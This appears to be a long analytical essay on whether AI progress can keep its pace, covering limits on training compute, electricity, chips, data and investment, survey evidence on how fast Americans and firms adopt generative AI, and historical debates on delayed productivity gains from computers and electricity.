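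Three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The rest comes from cheaper computing: the amount a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, close to the 1.4-fold of Moore's law. Only this part resembles the progress in chips, and chipmakers also had to keep hiring researchers to sustain that progress.

If companies stopped raising the budget for their largest training runs, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of 17 months. The effect on overall AI progress would depend on algorithms. Researchers call training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency "effective compute", and it now grows about 13-fold a year if efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year. With flat budgets and the same algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic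 gains depend entirely on larger training runs, it would grow about 1.9-fold a year, a quarter of the present rate on the same scale but still faster than Moore's law.

### Training time, chips, electricity and data

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest models in 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much training compute as today's if that compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Several limits could prevent this, and the first is probably the length of training runs.

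A company that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods it has at the start, while a rival that waits can use better ones. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, a run of *T* years ending on a given date achieves an amount proportional to *T* / *g*^*T*, which is largest when *T* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, though Epoch's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

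Leading AI companies have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of all the AI computing power in operation. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold.

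At those rates a company's share doubles in two and a half years. OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing, so they would have about 80% by the end of 2030 and could no longer grow faster than the total. In practice they would reach that limit sooner, because Google, Meta and xAI want the same chips. Some of the recent growth has already come from using rivals' chips rather than newly made ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year.

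Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. In 2025 the main shortages were in fast memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The factories that print the processors were not the constraint, so for now the supply of memory and packaging matters more to AI than the slow progress in shrinking transistors.

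Electricity supply depends on construction as much as generation. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Human Progress quotes a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers whose power needs doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need nine gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI's total data-centre capacity has grown faster, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

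If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to nearly 190 gigawatts, well over a third of the average power that the United States uses today. According to press reports, Altman told staff in September 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build 250 gigawatts by 2033. Even meeting that target would require growth of only about 1.7-fold a year after 2027. So OpenAI's power supply will probably grow more slowly than it has so far, even if every other input is plentiful.

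Training data could run short at about the same time. The Longterm Wiki reports an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which companies would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in step with model size, so if compute grows fivefold a year, training text should grow about 2.2-fold a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and at that growth rate the amount would reach 300 trillion around the start of 2028.

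The supply of training text is the easiest limit to get around, because developers can train on the same text several times or have models write new text. They can also use reinforcement learning, which needs tasks rather than documents, though it helps least with work that a computer can't grade.

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. Together with Oracle, they have also signed contracts for more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Chinese report on their filings (金融界, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounts for over $1 trillion of this and Meta for over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's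 share is rent for data centres, payable over as long as 30 years, under leases that have not yet started.

Anthropic is much smaller than these companies but has made commitments on the same scale. Its filing of 2 November disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave a timetable (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

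Anthropic's contracts don't guarantee that its computing will keep growing at the recent pace. After the first 12 months, they commit it to spending an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year before. Two more years of quadrupling would take that to $640 billion a year, nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026. Amodei has said that the company plans for a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected.

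Anthropic could still get into trouble. Some of its contracts require it to pay for computing capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). At the middle of that range, the sale would raise about $59 billion before fees, less than the first year of commitments. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money.

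Investors have started to worry about how much technology companies are spending. In late October, a fall in the Nasdaq 100 wiped out $1 trillion of market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the fall partly to plans by five technology companies to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026.

### The telecoms boom of 2000

The obvious precedent for the AI build-out is the rush to build telephone and internet networks in the late 1990s. Investment by American telecoms companies peaked at roughly $120 billion in 2000, a little over 1% of the country's economic output. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend the equivalent of more than 2% in 2026, although some of that money will go abroad or pay for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

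Telecoms companies laid too much optical fibre because they overestimated demand. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. It was in fact doubling about once a year. By 2002 most of the new fibre lay unused, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, had gone bankrupt.

Estimates of growth in demand for AI closely resemble the claim that misled those builders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for supply. But the investment can pay off with much slower growth in demand. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calculates that the industry stays solvent if the number of tokens grows about 1.9-fold a year. The threshold rises to 2.4-fold if efficiency improves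 faster than expected, because each chip can then serve more customers.

There is better evidence of demand for AI than there was for fibre, of which telecoms companies built more than they could sell. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would not happen if many chips were idle. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on having to buy computing at short notice, which costs it much more than capacity under long contracts.

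An AI crash would probably leave less behind than the telecom crash did. The unused fibre of 2002 still worked years later and helped make broadband cheap. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so an industry that stopped investing would soon be left with outdated equipment. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

### A slowdown due in 2026

The time horizons METR measures have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Soon after METR revised its figures in January 2026, one forecast attributed this to a temporary burst of reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months by 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute.

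Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one unit for reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning tenfold increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold rise increases it by 83%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5, which uses up a year's growth in compute. At least one company was near the point reached after the second increase by mid-2025, when xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining.

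The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives poor value once it is no longer cheap. He used OpenAI's published results to compare it with letting a model reason for longer before answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At fivefold growth a year, an increase that large would take almost six years. Ord concludes that most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

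Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however long they thought. Epoch adds that Ord had few data points, that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. This fall in cost weakens Ord's argument about cost more than his argument about pace, because a company at the frontier is always paying for capabilities that have not yet become cheap.

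The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the level to which the forecast expected it to return. Growth in the Epoch index has also changed little, from about 15 points a year in December 2025 to 14 in November 2026.

Comparing individual models gives a less clear answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours a year later, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 54 hours. METR's longest horizon for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. But the tasks had changed, and the error range for Opus 4.5 is so wide that the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from under four months to ten months. METR's trend is better evidence because it uses many models.

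The forecast may still have been right about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, so pretraining could have become the main source of progress just as the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. Under a scaling law, such a sudden change means that OpenAI either had hardly been raising its pretraining compute before or found much better methods or data. If it was catching up after a pause in scaling, the faster improvement from pretraining will also end.

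### What happens around 2028

The limits on training time, data, chips and electricity all start to matter between about 2027 and 2030, and a company can't easily get around one without running into another. Shorter training runs require more chips, which require more electricity and money. Epoch calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's AI computing, fourfold growth a year would require total investment to more than double annually. Investment would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, around 6% of the world's economic output. No industry has attracted investment on that scale, and AI could do so only by greatly speeding up economic growth.

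People who expect the pace to hold can point out that new sources of growth have kept appearing. When pretraining seemed to stall in 2024, reinforcement learning took over, and now pretraining is improving again. Chip density also rose in waves separated by flat stretches. Companies can also put more of their computing into a single model. One projection puts the cost of the most expensive training run at $1 billion in 2027. If that cost then grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $43 billion in 2030, close to what Anthropic now spends on all its computing in a year.

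AI progress would continue even if investment stopped growing. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If companies kept spending the same amount each year on chips that improved 1.49-fold annually, the stock would still double in the first year and grow by about 74% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. Researchers would have more computing for experiments every year, and better algorithms would let them do more with it.

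The case for a slowdown in compute is the stronger of the two because it rests on arithmetic, not on whether researchers find another new method in time. Investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is growing 84% a year, and because chips are getting cheaper, it buys about 2.7 times as much new computing each year as the year before. Leading AI companies' computing has grown faster than that only because they have taken a larger share of the total, which they can keep doing for perhaps two or three more years. After that, even if investment keeps growing at today's rate, their computing will grow nearly threefold a year instead of fourfold or fivefold. Progress at that pace would still be much faster than under Moore's law.

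## Is AI being taken up faster than computers and phones were?

AI has gained users faster than computers or mobile phones did. The best evidence comes from a national survey of Americans that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming began running in 2020. In August 2024 they added questions about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

### The same question, forty years apart

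In October 1984 the US government began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied that question, replacing the computer with generative AI. They survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online in each round, and also ask about use outside work. They compare technologies by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product, which they date to August 1981 for computers (the IBM PC), April 1995 for the internet (its opening to commercial traffic) and November 2022 for generative AI (ChatGPT).

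| Technology and date | Years since launch | Any use | Use at work | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 3 | About 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | About 20% | No figure | No figure |
| Internet, 2002 | 7 | About 60% | No figure | No figure |
| Generative AI, May 2026 | 3.5 | 62% | 45% | 55% |

AI reached about 60% of working-age Americans in half the time the internet took. Computer use at work did not reach 45% until about 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC came out. The AI row uses the team's latest data, from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and its companion series on use for work and outside work.

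The team first estimated that 39% of adults used AI in late 2024, and concluded that it was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in 2026, raises the estimate for late 2024 to 45% and concludes that AI was ahead of the PC at work too.

Start dates affect this comparison, as they did the earlier ones, and the team chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when popular home computers were on sale, would make the PC look even slower. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, would leave AI only about a year ahead of the internet. But GPT-3's customers were mainly software developers, so the matching date for the internet would also be earlier than 1995.

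People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others. To check this, the team compared its results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address, including some with no internet access. In February 2024, 27% of working-age adults told Pew they had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the team's survey about half a year later. The similar figures are reassuring, although the team's survey leaves out everyone over 64.

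### A free product on devices people already owned

The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a phone or a laptop could try ChatGPT for free. The team's first results suggest that this difference in cost greatly affected how fast people adopted each technology. Outside work, 34% of people used AI two years after launch, compared with 5% for computers after three years. At work, where employers bought the computers, the figures were 27% for AI and 25% for computers.

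Free software can spread even faster than AI has. Meta's social network Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023, while ChatGPT took about two months to gain as many users. Anyone with an Instagram account could join Threads with a few taps, so its growth reflected Instagram's size more than its own merits. Similarly, AI has spread faster than the PC did partly because billions of phones and computers were already in use.

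People counted as users also differ widely in how often they use AI. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that in November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. When personal use is included, about a quarter of users say they use it daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* That would make daily users about 15% of working-age adults.

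Both the 1984 question about computers and the recent one about AI counted people as users regardless of how often they used the technology, so the two are comparable in that respect. But computer users in 1984 probably spent more hours on computers, on average, than AI users now spend on AI. Many of them were secretaries and other office staff, who probably used a computer for much of the day. Office staff have been slow to take up AI, with 27% using it for work in 2025, compared with 63% of people in computing and mathematics.

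### Two and a half hours a week

*Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI use took up between 2% and 8% of all working hours in 2025. The range is wide because people were asked how many days they had used AI in the previous week and roughly how long they had used it each day, and their answers were recorded in broad bands such as "between 1 and 4 hours".

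The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives single estimates for each quarter.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours spent using AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 6.3% is an average over everyone, including people who never use AI. In a 40-hour week, it is about two and a half hours, and the time saved is 53 minutes.

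Most of the growth in hours came from new users. The number of weekly users rose by 39% and the hours by 54%, so hours per weekly user rose by about a tenth in almost two years. Workers also reported saving slightly less time for each hour of use, 21 minutes, down from 23, although the best models had improved greatly. New users may be doing work less suited to AI than the early enthusiasts were, which would hide gains among people who have used it longer.

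The survey questions may miss the biggest changes. People misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. The top answer for time saved is "more than 4 additional hours", so someone whose agent did three days' work counts the same as someone who saved five hours. The team also asks about time spent "actively using" AI, which leaves out the hours an agent works alone.

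In a newer part of the survey, described in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do and which ones they use AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but fewer than 3% of tasks are ones where most of the people who do them use AI, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). That share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

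### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

Surveys of American employers and workers in late 2025 and early January 2026 produced four very different figures for AI use.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each firm counting once (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees (Census Bureau) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 41% |
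| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | 78% |

Allen attributes most of the differences to which firms or people each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of these larger firms used AI and no other firm did, 0.9% of firms would use it, but 56% of workers would work for one that did.

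Weighting can't explain the whole gap, though. The 32% in the second row, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), is already weighted by employment but is still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. They may also know of uses that the person filling in a government form does not, and about a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents answer that they don't know.

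Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a company that used it only for marketing could truthfully answer no. When the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the share of firms answering yes jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The jump came from the new wording rather than a boom in AI use.

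Comparisons with Europe have similar problems. The European Union's statistics office names eight AI technologies and asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of them. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. If the same ratio held in America, 34% of firms there would have been using AI in early 2025, twice what the Bureau found with its broader question at the end of the year. A list of examples probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

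The Census Bureau has not changed its question since then. The share of firms using AI moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and TechInformed puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter. The share therefore rose three or four percentage points in about half a year. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose by about as much over the same period, from 41% to 45%.

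Surveys of executives give higher figures in other countries as well. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a later round in seven countries, between May and July 2026, executives expected only another 4% of firms, on balance, to start using AI over the next three years. If they are right, the share of firms using AI is close to levelling off, at least among the kind of firms these surveys reach.

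Surveys conflict on whether AI use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks three sets of figures, and one, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a recent fall. Gallup's shows a rise to 50% of employees in February 2026, but that includes anyone who uses AI at work at some point in the year. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reported that only 13% used it daily.

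### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful second measure because people can say they use a free product without valuing it much. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times the $1.4 billion it made a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Even the slower rate, if it lasted a year, would multiply revenue by 4.7.

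OpenAI is growing more slowly. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Press reports in September had given $70 billion, but that figure counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, so the reported revenues overstate the gap between the two companies.

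The iPhone earned more than OpenAI at a similar point after launch. Apple's accounts show iPhone sales of about $11 billion, or roughly $16 billion in today's money, in the quarter that ended in September 2011, just over four years after the phone's launch. OpenAI's $10 billion came just under four years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than the iPhone did then. Anthropic has also grown faster than iPhone sales did in Apple's 2011 financial year, when they rose by less than 90%.

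Internet advertising grew faster than the iPhone. According to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, American sales rose from $267 million in 1996 to $8.1 billion in 2000, a 30-fold increase. They then fell by about a quarter in two years after the dotcom crash, even as the share of Americans online kept rising. So two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence that people have stopped taking up AI, and could simply mean that customers have moved to Anthropic.

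Revenue also suggests that some customers are using AI much more heavily, which the surveys barely detect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, while the share of American workers using AI rose by only about a fifth between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies sell worldwide, but new users alone can't account for the difference. The most likely explanation is that a fairly small number of businesses, especially those that write software, now run agents for many hours at a time. Allen similarly suggests that a few uses, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

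### Rich countries and poor ones

Workers use AI more in the United States than in Europe. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the kinds of workers and firms each country has, and also finds that AI use is higher where managers encourage it. American firms had an earlier lead over European firms in computers and software too.

The gap between rich and poor countries is larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. These estimates are based on data from people's devices, and they put the American figure at 28%, about half of what Bick and colleagues found by surveying people. The ratio between regions is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves.

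AI compares well with the mobile phone on that ratio. The International Telecommunication Union counted about 23 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in developing countries in 2005 and 82 in developed ones, a ratio of 3.6. By 2010 the ratio had fallen to about 1.7, close to the 1.75 in Microsoft's figures for AI. AI reached that level in three years, compared with three decades for mobile phones after the first commercial network.

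Microsoft warned that the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries was widening, from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year. The gap in mobile-phone subscriptions also widened, from about 39 per 100 people in 2001 to 59 in 2005, before it started to close. Gaps usually widen when richer countries reach the steep part of the S-curve of adoption first, so the widening is no reason to expect poorer countries to stay behind.

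AI may find it harder than basic phones did to reach the poorest people. A basic phone worked for people who could not read and had no electricity at home, as long as they could charge it somewhere. Using a chatbot normally requires an internet connection, which more than two billion people still lack, and the models work best in English and other widely written languages. AI has spread quickly in poorer countries among people who already have smartphones, but reaching everyone else depends on the same masts, handsets and cheap data that the mobile internet needs to expand.

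### From first use to deep use

People in rich countries started using AI quickly, which is good evidence that price and access are not limiting its use there. The remaining barriers are harder to remove by making AI cheaper. Among medical secretaries, for instance, the rate of AI use is 17%, although a common method based on the content of a job predicts 61%. Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy rules and the cost of mistakes explain such gaps.

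First use seems to lead to more use. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and those whose work suits it are also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think people find further uses for AI once they have made the initial effort to learn it. If so, the millions who started in 2025 and 2026 will use it more in the next few years. But people who find AI useful are also more likely to start early, which could explain part of the pattern.

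At its recent growth rate, the share of working hours spent using AI would double about every 2.8 years and reach half around the end of 2034, 12 years after ChatGPT's launch. Computers took about as long to reach half of American workers, but that figure counts anyone who used one at all. The AI projection is rough and assumes that people will keep working alongside AI as they do now. If they hand whole jobs to agents, the hours they spend using AI could fall just as it starts to do much more of the work.

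## Must AI's economic effects wait decades, as those of computers did?

By 1984 a quarter of American workers used a computer for their job, but growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, had slowed. US productivity grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). Economists call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

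Computers took decades to affect the economy partly because they were a small share of it and of its equipment. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, began his review of the usual explanations with this point. Equipment's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. If computers earned 1% of national income and their stock grew 25% a year, they would add only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

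Productivity growth finally picked up around 1995. Output per hour in American business rose by 3.2% a year until 2004, then by 1.3% a year until 2015. Nine years at the faster rate left it about 18% higher than nine years at the slower one would have. Much of the early gain came from making computers rather than using them. Quartz's *Computers aren’t making us better workers like they used to* reports that producers of information technology, only 5% of the economy, accounted for over half of the growth in total factor productivity in the late 1990s. (Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.)

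The economist John Fernald found the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 in the industries that make information technology or use it heavily, and estimated that trend growth had returned close to its 1973–1995 pace. Some people suspected that official figures missed the value of new digital services. In *Does Growing Mismeasurement Explain Disappointing Growth?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2017) found no evidence that measurement had got worse, and noted that free internet services mostly affect leisure.

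The boom therefore began 14 years after the IBM PC, or 44 years after the first commercial computers went on sale in 1951, and lasted less than a decade. The delay was decades long only if it is counted from 1951.

### Electric motors in steam factories

In *Computer and Dynamo*, Stanford economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. He wanted to show economists that there had been a long wait for a new technology's economic effects before. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors supplied about 78% of that power (Devine 1983).

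A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, so a machine's position depended more on the drive belts than on the order of the work. Many of the first factories to switch to electricity put a big motor where the engine had been, which saved some fuel, but they otherwise ran as before.

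The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of production, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners were reluctant to scrap working steam plants. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to lay out such a factory. David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

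Electrification involved two overlapping delays, because electric motors were slow to reach factories and factories were slow to change their layout. AI has mostly avoided the first kind of delay, so the dispute is about how long businesses will take to reorganize around AI.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that promising new technology and disappointing productivity statistics are likely to occur together while an economy restructures. They later named this pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after a new general-purpose technology arrives and then climbs above where it started.

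The dip is partly an accounting effect. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI by writing down procedures, tidying data and retraining colleagues. The new methods then add $400,000 a year to output.

| Period | Goods made per year | Redesign work per year | Measured output per employee | Actual output per employee |
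|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Two years of redesign | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $10.4 million | None | $104,000 | $104,000 |

Statisticians would have counted a $2 million machine as investment. The redesign also cost $2 million, in lost production, but they did not count it because the firm did the work itself and there was no invoice. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% and then jumps by nearly 16%, although the real improvement is 4%. The later figures are also misleading, because the extra $400,000 looks like a rise in total factor productivity when it is a 20% return on the uncounted investment.

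In their 2021 paper on the J-curve, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would raise measured American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The idea is plausible but hard to disprove, because economists can interpret weak productivity as the bottom of the J and strong productivity as the upstroke. To use it as evidence about AI, an economist would have to show that firms are diverting large amounts of work into redesign.

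### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the fullest argument that AI will follow the same slow path. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting a small effect. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because improvements must pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The table below draws on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

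| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and errors can be dangerous |
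| Adaptation | Heavily personalised products and services | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs must change |

At the first stage, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI research, which neglected neural networks for decades, may now be neglecting whatever should replace the transformer. This is the weakest of the four limits, because capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, despite any crowding of researchers into one approach.

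The second limit has more support. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A product also has to work nearly every time, and a model's average score can rise without the model becoming dependable. Kapoor and Narayanan have since proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

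Their main evidence on adoption comes from about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance rates. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly for safety reasons. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

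The last stage often requires many people to agree. A September 2025 guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. The guide adds that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the bottleneck remains. Some gains also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the court does not resolve the case any sooner.

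Slow adoption may also hold back invention. Developers have already trained AI on most of the text on the internet, so Narayanan argues that it must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it.

Their position has become more conditional. In the September guide they said that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles outside an AI system remain however much its design improves. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave in Seoul on 9 July, Narayanan (2026) gave the condition more prominence, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification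 is sensible, but it means the framework is no longer an argument against people who expect exactly that discontinuity.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, went further in treating speed limits as things to change. They accept, for instance, that clinical trials could still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, and then ask how regulators could make testing faster. They still expect people and organisations, more than capabilities, to set the pace. But rewriting rules can shorten the delays they cause, so the original essay's forecast of decades depends partly on politics.

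### Three ways to shorten the delay

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. The group expects fast change mainly because of this recursive self-improvement. But its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the essay's account of adoption, and that argument can hold even without superintelligence.

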